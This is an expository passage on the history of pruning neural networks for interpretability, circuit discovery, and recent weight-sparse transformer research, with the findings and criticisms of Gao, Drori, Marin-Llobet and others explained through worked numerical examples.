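A graph of learned parts describes a replacement for the original network, unlike a circuit found with a mask over frozen weights. Yan and colleagues measure how well a circuit works relative to the unpruned replacement, so a circuit with a perfect score may still not match the original. Suppose the original model prefers the right answer by 4, the replacement by 3 and the circuit by 2.7. The circuit keeps 90% of the replacement's preference but only 67.5% of the original's. To be fair, Yan and colleagues compared circuits only between replacements with almost the same loss. They used a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method because the standard version never came close enough to the original model in these tests.

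Matching the original weights more closely doesn't guarantee a closer match in behaviour. Yan and colleagues approximated a GPT-2 matrix using a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original. Fitting the weights alone left an error in the weights equal to 36.6% of the matrix's size. Fitting the matrix's outputs on real text left a larger error, 41.5%, but produced a version that predicted text better. Still, a version's match to the original on typical text is weak evidence that it will match on rare inputs.

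A replacement may also contain structure that the original model doesn't have. In the Llama circuits, Chen and colleagues found that the feature for words starting with "J" overlapped with a feature for the name "Jacob". One of their explanations is that the "Jacob" feature is a spare copy that appeared when the transcoder was trained to imitate the model. If so, the graph would show a backup mechanism that belongs to the transcoder and not to Llama.

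Bushnaq and colleagues argue that transcoders have a deeper problem, because they compute in a different form from the layers they imitate. This makes it hard to relate their features to the model's weights, or to predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text. Splitting the original weights reduces this problem, although how to split them is still learned. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their units can change with the calibration text, the starting values and the chosen sparsity, and describe their circuits as explanations specific to a task and a procedure.

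## Whether interest faded, and the reasons on record

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues wrote that "progress towards interpretability via pruning is limited", the clearest statement that the hope of 1988 had not been met. The remark is one sentence in their review of related work. It cites Hassibi and Stork's 1992 paper for the early hope and a 2022 paper for the limited progress. Conmy and colleagues didn't write that anyone had given up on pruning, or why.

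### The paper behind the verdict

In *DeepCuts*, Grover, Gawri and Manku (2022) wanted to compress BERT so that it could run on mobile devices and single graphics processors. They adapted two interpretability methods for making heat maps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, to better choose which weights to delete. Conmy and colleagues, by contrast, were discussing pruning as a way to interpret networks.

Both of their scores build on a standard one, which multiplies a weight w by the slope of the error L with respect to that weight and ignores the sign. Smooth-Cut averages the slope over ten runs with a little random noise added at every layer, because a single slope can be erratic. Cam-Cut adds a third factor:

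score = |w · ∂L/∂w · (a + 10)|

where a is the average total arriving at the unit that the weight feeds. Grover and colleagues tested the scores on judging sentiment, sentence similarity and grammar. When they halved BERT's size, the choice of score made little difference. At a third of the original size, which left about 14% of the weights they were willing to prune, their scores generally did better than magnitude pruning.

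Grover and colleagues list insight into BERT last among their five contributions, and they base it on comparing the weights that each score kept. Cam-Cut and Smooth-Cut chose sets that overlapped by about 95% in the layers before the last one, and they concluded that very different scores may lead to the same subnetwork. But these two scores probably differ very little. Grover and colleagues observed that the layers' outputs are much smaller than 1. If an output a ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, the term a + 10 in Cam-Cut ranges only from 9.9 to 10.1, so Cam-Cut ranks weights almost exactly as the standard score does. Smooth-Cut ranks them by a smoothed version of the standard score.

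They also observed that magnitude pruning agreed less with the new scores in BERT's higher layers. They took this as a sign that the lower and middle layers store general knowledge of language, while the higher ones are more specific to the task. This may be true, but it doesn't explain how BERT judges a sentence, and they didn't try to work that out from the pruned model.

*DeepCuts* therefore neither measures progress towards interpretability nor reviews earlier attempts. At most, it illustrates how little recent pruning research aims at understanding. Frankle and Bau's finding that pruning did not make interpretable units more common in ResNet-50 would have been better support, but Conmy and colleagues don't cite it. Their verdict still fits what researchers have found in large networks, but it fits research from the 1990s less well, since Lu and colleagues recovered exact rules from small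 pruned networks.

### What surveys record

Reviews of pruning hardly mention using it to understand networks. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), which covers 81 papers, presents pruning as a way to reduce the resources a network needs once it is in use. *Compressing BERT* (2020) describes pruning as compression, as a limit on how complicated the network's behaviour can be, and as a search for a sparse design, but not as a source of insight. In *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), the table of methods for BERT has columns for the share of weights removed, the amount of computation and the scores on five language benchmarks, but none for interpretability.

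There is no known count of papers that pruned networks to understand them, so publication numbers can't show whether interest rose or fell.

Surveys of interpretability discuss pruning as a new idea. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), which covers research on how BERT works, refers to a "nascent discussion" of pruning as a way to analyse models. The reasoning is that a compressed model consists of parts that are useful for prediction, so finding out what those parts do may explain the whole network. For example, some BERT heads seem to encode the roles of people and things in an event. If disabling these heads doesn't hurt BERT's performance on a task, that suggests it doesn't use the knowledge they hold. Research on self-repair has since weakened this inference, because other heads may take over when some are disabled.

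In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works, focusing on methods for interpreting the internal parts of networks. They restated the old argument for pruning as a warning that many weights and neurons do nothing important, so a person may waste effort interpreting them. They suggested that compression might help by removing them. In their discussion of sparsity, they listed only four works that explored interpretability through pruning, including Frankle and Bau's and one that combined sparsity with other techniques to help a person edit a model.

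Räuker and colleagues found mixed results. They cited one study in which the neurons that survived compression were more interpretable, with only a marginal loss in performance, and another, by Frankle and Bau, which found no increase in interpretability. They concluded that sparse weights make the relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse, but may not make individual neurons easier to interpret. Most later tests measured individual neurons or heat maps, so they could have missed the benefit that Räuker and colleagues thought more likely.

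They also called research linking interpretability with compression and several neighbouring fields "relatively sparse" and wanted more of it. Two years later, von Rad and Seuffert wrote that pruning's effect on interpretability had received less attention than its effect on performance, and that a few recent works had begun exploring it.

All three accounts describe a small, young line of research rather than an old one that people had abandoned, although Mozer and Smolensky had proposed the idea in 1988. No researcher who once pruned networks to understand them appears to have published an explanation for stopping.

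Limited progress also does not by itself explain a move away from pruning, because few other interpretability methods had a much better record in 2022. Räuker and colleagues called interpretability research as a whole "largely unproductive" and wrote that it had produced few tools useful in the real world. They noted that many of the successes in studying circuits involved toy models and intensive work by experts.

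### Five possible causes

Researchers gave no reason for leaving, so any explanation has to be inferred from the pattern of the research. The table lists five possible reasons, the evidence to expect if each had mattered, and the earliest date it could have had an effect.

| Possible cause | Expected sign | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Tests showed no gain in interpretability | Researchers cite the tests when they choose other methods, and fewer tests follow | 2019 |
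| Pruning research served speed and memory | Reviews of pruning leave out understanding | 1989 |
| Retraining turned the pruned network into a different one | Researchers who want insight stop retraining | 1988 |
| Superposition shifted attention from neurons to features | Researchers give superposition as a reason for not pruning | 2022 |
| Circuit discovery took over the useful methods | Papers on circuits reuse pruning algorithms | 2020 |

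Two decades separate the last rule-extraction papers of the 1990s from Frankle and Bau's test in 2019. Surveys of interpretability contain little about those years, and Conmy and colleagues' two citations are from 1992 and 2022. If interest did fade, it most likely did so in this period, which would mean that Frankle and Bau's results, superposition and circuit discovery all came too late to have caused it.

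Researchers in the 1990s described some problems whose timing could explain a loss of interest, but they were trying to solve them. Setiono and Leow wrote about how long retraining took, and Thrun wrote about hidden units that don't represent anything clear. Networks were also about to become much larger than any from which researchers had extracted rules. Thrun's argument comes closest to a reason for leaving, but it was an objection to describing networks unit by unit rather than to pruning.

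Frankle and Bau's negative result didn't discourage further tests. At least seven papers from 2023 to 2026 examined how pruning affects heat maps, individual units or known circuits, including papers by von Rad and Seuffert and by Cassano and colleagues. Räuker and colleagues cited the negative result and still recommended more research. But the focus shifted to side effects, with many of the later papers examining whether a network compressed for other reasons can still be explained. Cassano and colleagues, for instance, chose magnitude pruning because they considered it state of the art, rather than because they expected it to expose a mechanism.

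The evidence that pruning research aimed to increase speed and save memory is much stronger, and Conmy and colleagues come closest to giving this explanation. They say the pruning literature is typically concerned with faster networks and less storage, unlike their own work. Even Frankle and Bau's abstract begins with storage, computation and energy. But this focus was hardly new. Le Cun and colleagues were already trying to build smaller networks that made fewer errors, and Hassibi and Stork's remarks about intelligibility were a small part of a paper about accuracy and size. Insight was a minority aim from the start, and growth in compression research could make it seem to have declined even if the amount of work on it stayed the same.

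The dominance of compression may have held the minority back in a more practical way. Researchers who wanted to understand a network had to choose among pruning methods designed for other purposes, with little guidance on how they differed. According to *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, a quarter of the papers it surveyed compared their method with no other pruning method, and half compared it with at most one. No combination of network and data set appeared in even a third of the papers. This made it hard to tell which method best preserved accuracy, and harder still to tell which best preserved a mechanism.

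Retraining is the only one of the five objections that researchers both explained and acted on. Hamblin and colleagues ruled out fine-tuning because they wanted circuits that the network already contained. Conmy and colleagues considered learned masks a useful comparison for their own method because masks leave the weights unchanged. Both groups changed how they pruned because of the objection, but they kept removing parts. Researchers who prune whole networks have mostly continued to retrain them because accuracy otherwise falls too far.

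The case that superposition turned researchers away from pruning rests largely on hindsight. Räuker and colleagues listed neurons that respond to several unrelated things as a hazard for interpretation, but in mid-2022 they wrote that how and why such neurons form "remains an open question", so researchers knew of the problem before they could explain it. A year later, Conmy and colleagues cited Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition as research on features and didn't mention it in their paragraph on pruning. Their algorithm removes connections between whole heads and layers, which superposition affects too. Researchers who turned to features, such as Chen and colleagues, then pruned graphs of features. Superposition is a good argument that whole-network pruning was unlikely to work in large language models, and it changed which parts people prune, but there is no sign that anyone stopped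 pruning because of it.

Pruning and circuit discovery are clearly linked. Two of the three methods that Conmy and colleagues compared, Cao and colleagues' learned masks and Michel and colleagues' importance scores, came from earlier research on removing parts of language models. In their diagram of ACDC, Conmy and colleagues tell the user to "prune unimportant connections", and they refer to the results as compressed networks.

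They nevertheless insisted that ACDC is different from pruning, because the networks it finds are meant to reflect the circuits the model uses and because its purpose isn't to make the model faster. Both reasons concern ACDC's purpose rather than how it works. If pruning means removing parts of a trained network, ACDC is a pruning algorithm, and Mozer and Smolensky would have recognised its basic step of comparing performance with and without a part.

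But the idea of circuit discovery didn't come only from pruning. Conmy and colleagues, who set out to automate ablation experiments that researchers had been doing by hand, trace much of the related research to the study of causation. They describe the last stage of the manual work as a long series of these experiments "with the goal of removing as many unnecessary components and connections" as possible. Researchers who started from questions about cause and effect had arrived at the same operation as those who started from compression, and then borrowed the compression researchers' algorithms. This would explain why researchers often don't present their papers on circuits as a continuation of the hope of 1988.

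### The case that pruning for insight narrowed

All this supports a different reading of the history, in which researchers kept pruning for insight but narrowed the target from a whole network to one behaviour. The timing fits this reading, since *A Primer in BERTology* described the discussion as new in 2020, the same year Csordás and colleagues published their masks, and Cao and colleagues published their subnetworks in 2021. Differences in terminology made the connection harder to see. Räuker and colleagues put pruning under sparsity, but gave learned masks a separate heading and mentioned them again under circuits, so a reader who looked only for the word "pruning" would have missed much of the research that used it successfully.

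Prasanna and colleagues' work on BERT shows how gradual the change was. They tested ideas from whole-network pruning but pruned a separate copy of BERT for each of nine tasks. If they had frozen the weights and chosen a narrower task, their experiment would have been a search for circuits.

Research on sparsity in larger parts of a network also continued. The stated goal of *SPADE* (2023) was to advance interpretable machine learning by "demonstrating the positive effect of model pruning on neural network interpretability". That same year, Conmy and colleagues called progress limited. Cassano and colleagues cite earlier work in which placing a sparse linear model on top of an ordinary dense network made the whole easier to debug. Similarly, in the 2020 experiment with handwritten digits, the diagram became readable when the researchers pruned only the later layers. In both cases, sparsity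 helped in the part of the network a person would read, and the rest could stay dense.

The weakness of this reading is that it substitutes a narrower aim for the original one. Mozer and Smolensky wanted to describe what a network does, whereas a circuit for choosing between two names describes a tiny fraction of what GPT-2 does. Conmy and colleagues mention a "speculative goal" of understanding whole models, perhaps by describing all their circuits and how these fit together. That would reconnect the two aims, but nobody has done it for a language model. It would also be difficult, because circuits share parts, several circuits can account for the same behaviour, and each circuit depends on the prompts researchers used to find it. People who say that interest in understanding whole networks faded can therefore be right even if interest in explaining single behaviours continued.

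Some researchers have turned away from trying to understand whole networks, not just from pruning. *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, an essay on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, acknowledges that some people have moved to "more pragmatic approaches" that promise more immediate value. The essay still defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, on the grounds that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on when several explanations fit the same behaviour. Its main evidence of progress is that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including in recent work on sparsely connected networks.

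## Training networks to be sparse before pruning them, 2025–2026

Researchers trained nearly all the networks described so far with every connection available, then pruned them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead made language models sparse during training, then pruned them for one behaviour at a time.

### Magnitude pruning after every training step

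Gao and colleagues trained transformers much like GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept was the same for every matrix and shrank gradually over the first half of training, from all the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also made the biases and the vectors that represent tokens sparse. They restricted activations less, letting about a quarter of them be nonzero.

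This is magnitude pruning, so Hassibi and Stork's objection that a small weight can be necessary still applies. But each step computes a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, so a deleted weight can return if an update makes it one of the largest in its matrix. The other weights also have the rest of training to adapt.

One part of the model stayed dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

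### Why the network learns differently

A dense network can use all its weights, so it loses nothing by spreading a concept over many channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. Suppose it stores "inside a string" as a pattern over 100 channels, and 50 neurons use it. Reading the pattern takes 5,000 weights, but 50 would be enough if the concept had a channel to itself. If the number of nonzero weights is limited, spreading the concept out uses 4,950 weights that could do something else. Sharing neurons through superposition also takes extra weights. In the triangle of three features, reading the second feature takes two weights, because both neurons hold part of it.

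Pruning a dense network after training can't produce this effect, because the concepts are already spread out by then. Frankle and Bau's pruned ResNet-50 is an intermediate case, since it relearned most of its task with few connections, but those connections were selected using a dense network. Frankle and Bau counted interpretable units, whereas Gao and colleagues measured how many connections a behaviour needs, so their results don't contradict each other.

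With the total number of weights fixed, sparser models predicted code less well but had smaller circuits. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved prediction and made the circuits smaller, because the nonzero weights could go in more places and each neuron had fewer of them. More training text also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

### Learning a mask with a step function

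Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, it chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable defined earlier holds a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The nodes are much smaller than the heads and layers in ACDC. Each node is a single neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

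Every node i gets an adjustable number τᵢ between −1 and 1, which controls a gate:

gate = 1 if τᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

An open gate leaves the node's activation unchanged, while a closed gate fixes it at its average over the training data. The same mask must apply to every prompt and every position in the text.

Like Csordás and colleagues' on/off switches, a step function has no useful slope, so the method uses a surrogate gradient. When it runs the model, it uses the exact step. When it computes gradients, it substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

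σ(τᵢ)(1 − σ(τᵢ))

This equals 0.25 when τᵢ is 0 and about 0.20 when τᵢ is 1 or −1, so every gate receives a signal, including closed ones that should reopen. Each gate is always either fully open or fully closed, unlike the gates in subnetwork probing.

Training minimises the error on the task plus a small penalty for each node kept. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per node. If opening a gate lowers the error at a rate of 0.00005, the penalty outweighs the benefit, and τᵢ falls until the gate closes. If opening the gate lowers the error at a rate of 0.001, it stays open.

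Afterwards, Gao and colleagues adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit reached a fixed error, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They also rescaled the circuit's final scores, though they weren't sure this was justified in general. The results depended heavily on the settings, so they tuned these separately for every combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs for each.

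### Sixteen times fewer connections

On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. This held at every level of error tested.

Counting edges somewhat favours the sparse model. The method removes nodes, and in a dense model every weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense circuit has 100 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes might have 15. Part of the sixteenfold difference may therefore simply reflect the model's sparsity. Having fewer edges still makes the calculation easier to trace, because each edge is a step to follow.

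Gao and colleagues tested whether their small circuits were sufficient and necessary. To test sufficiency, they held everything outside the circuit at its average, and the model could still do the task. To test necessity, they removed only the circuit, and performance collapsed. Unlike in GPT-2 Small, backup parts didn't rescue the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, reports that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

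### How a sparse model closes a string

Researchers still have to explain how a small circuit works. Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw completely. The prompt contains an opening parenthesis followed by a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to produce the matching mark at the end. The first MLP layer computes two numbers at each position. One detects quotation marks and is positive on either kind. The other distinguishes the two kinds, since it is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.

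An attention head in a later layer uses both the quote detector and the quote type. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The larger the product of query and key, the more attention a position receives, and the head copies each position's value in proportion to that attention. In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value.

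Suppose the product is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions. Attention is proportional to the exponential of these products, so the opening mark gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98% of it. If the value there is +1 for a double mark, the head adds 0.98 to the residual stream, which raises the score for a closing double mark. If the value is −1 for a single mark, the head adds −0.98.

The query in this circuit hardly varies, so Gao and colleagues treated it as a constant. To check this, they fixed the query on all kinds of training text, which raised the model's prediction error by 0.000026. Removing the head's output raised it by 0.000147, more than five times as much. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning throughout the training text.

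Only 41 edges connect the circuit's four main components to the whole network, and 9 of those edges belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues were therefore optimistic that someone could have found this mechanism by following the connections, without first choosing the task.

### Counting brackets, and a failure on long lists

In the second task, the model has to close a list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". The mechanism has three steps:

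1. The vector for "[" writes to three channels of the residual stream, and an attention head combines them into a detector for opening brackets.
2. The head attends equally to every earlier token, so it outputs the average of the detector over the text. A higher average stands for deeper nesting.
3. A second head turns the average into a decision. Its query grows with the average and competes with a fixed learned amount that absorbs attention. Only inside a nested list is the query large enough to win, and the head then raises the score for "]]".

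The second step is a poor way to count, because an average depends on the text's length as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector outputs 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head's threshold is 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] (wrong) |
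| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then found them in the unpruned model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Of the work so far, this comes closest to the direct test that the image classifier experiments lacked. Researchers used their explanation of a pruned network to predict what the original would do on new inputs. The prediction was also surprising, since nothing in the model's ordinary performance suggested that longer lists would confuse it. The result in dense models is weaker evidence about how those models work. They may also average over the text, but other ways of counting could fail on long lists too.

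The bracket circuit needed more manual work than the quote circuit. Gao and colleagues reduced it to a diagram of 7 nodes and 4 edges by removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up others to compensate. For example, a head in the next layer appeared to repeat the count and strengthen the result. Removing that head's contribution raised the prediction error on ordinary code by 0.004, but replacing it with a scaled copy of the first head's raised the error by only 0.0007. The two heads were mostly doing the same job, so sparse training evidently leaves some redundancy. Gao and colleagues warned that merging parts in this way can hide superposition.

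The circuit's channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues thought it would be hard to trace this mechanism without knowing the task.

In the third circuit, the model tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that creates the set or string. When the name appears again, a later head attends to the token carrying that name and copies the type from it. The paper describes this mechanism only in outline.

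### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with small two-layer models trained on simple children's stories, one dense and three sparse. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the smaller circuit sizes don't follow automatically from the sparse models having fewer weights.

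The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they didn't work the way the full model does:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right ending was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No model would have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10.
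- **Missing attention.** In the full model, a head looks back from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and still succeeded, because the only values left were ones that are strong on names and weak elsewhere.
- **Changed roles.** One node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.
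- **Different behaviour on new sentences.** In the simplified indirect-object task, a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him", for Leo. Drori pruned on sentences whose two people were of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it must have been using the first name.

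The last result shows that the doubt about Csordás and colleagues' "jump twice" experiment was reasonable, since these masks dropped a mechanism that their training examples didn't require. Pruning again from different random starts also gave circuits that behaved completely differently on the new sentences.

One cause may be the rescaling of the residual stream, which also contributes to self-repair. After pruning, this rescaling can let a few nodes that had little influence in the full model determine the answer. When Drori kept the rescaling at its original strength, the circuits needed many more nodes. One model's circuits then worked better on the new sentences, but another's worked worse.

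Part of the problem may lie in how Drori removed nodes. Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages (mean ablation). One reader replied that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in their group's experiments. Drori later thought that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

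Drori concluded that the flaw is in the pruning algorithm rather than in sparse training. This seems right, and it casts more doubt on some of OpenAI's results than on others. Gao and colleagues tested their explanation of the bracket circuit on the full model, and its predictions held. But they studied only three of the 20 circuits this closely, and the sixteenfold figure is an average over all 20. For the rest, the necessity test shows that certain nodes are necessary in the full model, but those nodes could still have a different function after pruning.

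Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. To pass it, a circuit must still work when supposedly irrelevant nodes are set to any values they take on ordinary text, not just their averages. They found this much harder to achieve in early experiments.

In a reply to Drori, a researcher who works on splitting weights into components suggested a different remedy, which is to let an adversary choose which of the unwanted nodes to switch off and which to leave on, so as to do the most damage. When many nodes are all removed completely, the deletions can be chosen so that their harmful effects happen to cancel out. A circuit that survives the adversary's choices can't depend on a lucky combination. Bushnaq and colleagues follow the same principle when they search for harmful combinations in their 2026 decomposition.

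### Asking when a single weight matters

Researchers can also avoid misleading circuits by not extracting circuits at all. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person can understand individual weights across all the text a model normally handles. They set each sampled weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave the passages containing those tokens to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each proposing a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

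They then tested each rule in two ways. Let E₀ be the full model's prediction error and E₁ its error without the weight. They first switched the weight back on only where the rule applies, which gives an error E_f, and then only where it doesn't, which gives E_n.

recovery = 1 − (E_f − E₀)/(E₁ − E₀)

inverse = 1 − (E_n − E₀)/(E₁ − E₀)

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose that removing a weight raises the error by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.0002 of that increase, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes rules like "always", which would have a perfect recovery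 but explain nothing.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the test to one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70M, a small dense language model. The last column counts a weight only if its rule reliably passed on ten more text samples.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
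|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori make the fairest comparison, since they share a design and were trained on the same stories. On the strictest count, the sparse model had more than six times the other's share of interpretable weights. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages varied by up to about 30 points. The abstract of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which doesn't match any column of their table. They also conclude that people can explain the great majority of the parameters in these models, but this includes the zero weights, which make up about 98% or 99% of the total. On the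 strictest count, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule.

The share was higher, about a quarter, among the weights with the largest effects. It might rise further with a richer set of rules. One weight in the network that closes strings scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the rule could also use the previous eight tokens. The method could not handle rules about meaning or anything that requires tracking a long passage.

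The individual weights of a neuron sometimes showed details that its activations did not. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron responded to numbers, and some of its nine incoming weights mattered for one-digit numbers while others mattered for two- or three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that responded to verbs such as "said" and "whispered" also had weights that lowered its activation on "thought" and "believed".

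These rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the calculation. A weight that matters on "import" could be helping the model predict a package name or preventing some other continuation, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. A circuit does give the steps of a calculation, but it may not match the full model, which the weight study uses.

### The cost of sparse training

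Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think irregular sparsity can never be as efficient as dense calculation, even on hardware built for it.

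The method also scaled poorly beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, about the size of AlexNet. Barez and colleagues list unstable training and poor scalability as its main limitations. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers calls the expense "a terrible cost" but defends the method as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights.

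The models and tasks are also simple. The models learned from code written by larger OpenAI models, and part of it was deliberately plain and repetitive. Each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two endings. On the harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Gao and colleagues expect that complicated behaviour in a more capable model would produce enormous circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand. They also accept that such behaviour may have no simple description.

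Because of the expense, they don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They hope instead to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, from 2020, and to look for mechanisms that dense models share. A little evidence suggests that the two kinds of model resemble each other. Sparse and dense models do badly on largely the same tokens, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different starting weights. But models can do badly on the same tokens and still predict them in different ways.

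### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Bridges connect a sparse model to a dense one more directly. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of small translators, one from the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and one back. Training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded mixed runs, in which one model handles the early layers and the other takes over, when the final predictions matched the dense model's.

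In one experiment, the sparse and dense models each had four layers, and the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The sparse model had a channel that encoded whether the mark was single or double. The experimenters calculated how that channel would change if the mark were single, used the bridge to convert this into a change in the dense model's activations, and added it to them. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

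A second experiment used the fact that, in Python, "while True" needs a colon and "return True" doesn't. Moving the relevant sparse channel towards its "while" value made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

These experiments show that a channel with a clear meaning in the sparse model corresponds to something that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model calculates it through the same steps. Training the sparse model to match the dense one makes the correspondence more likely, but the sparse model is still a learned replacement, with the same risks as a transcoder. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary. Drori also trained sparse models with bridges but didn't use the bridges in any of the tests.

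Other researchers start from the dense model and make only part of it sparse. Yan and colleagues factorise its weights. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, leave the weights dense and limit which tokens can exchange information. In each head, a gate between positions i and j opens with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where q and k are the query and key. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction error below a chosen limit. A multiplier automatically adjusts the balance between sparsity and accuracy, giving sparsity more weight whenever the error is under the limit.

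In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the possible links between positions stayed active, and the prediction error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, with about 7 billion weights, is far larger than any model Gao and colleagues could train. In that model, 0.44% of the links stayed active and the error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of heads that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy the next letter of a repeated sequence, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the change and 9 afterwards. Across their tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

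The fine-tuned model may do these tasks differently from the original, since the training is meant to reorganise its attention. A circuit of 9 heads explains the fine-tuned GPT-2, but researchers would need separate evidence that those heads have the same function in the original. The MLP layers also remain dense, so their neurons can still share features. Draye and colleagues suggest combining sparse attention with sparse weights, and leave open whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would form even simpler circuits.
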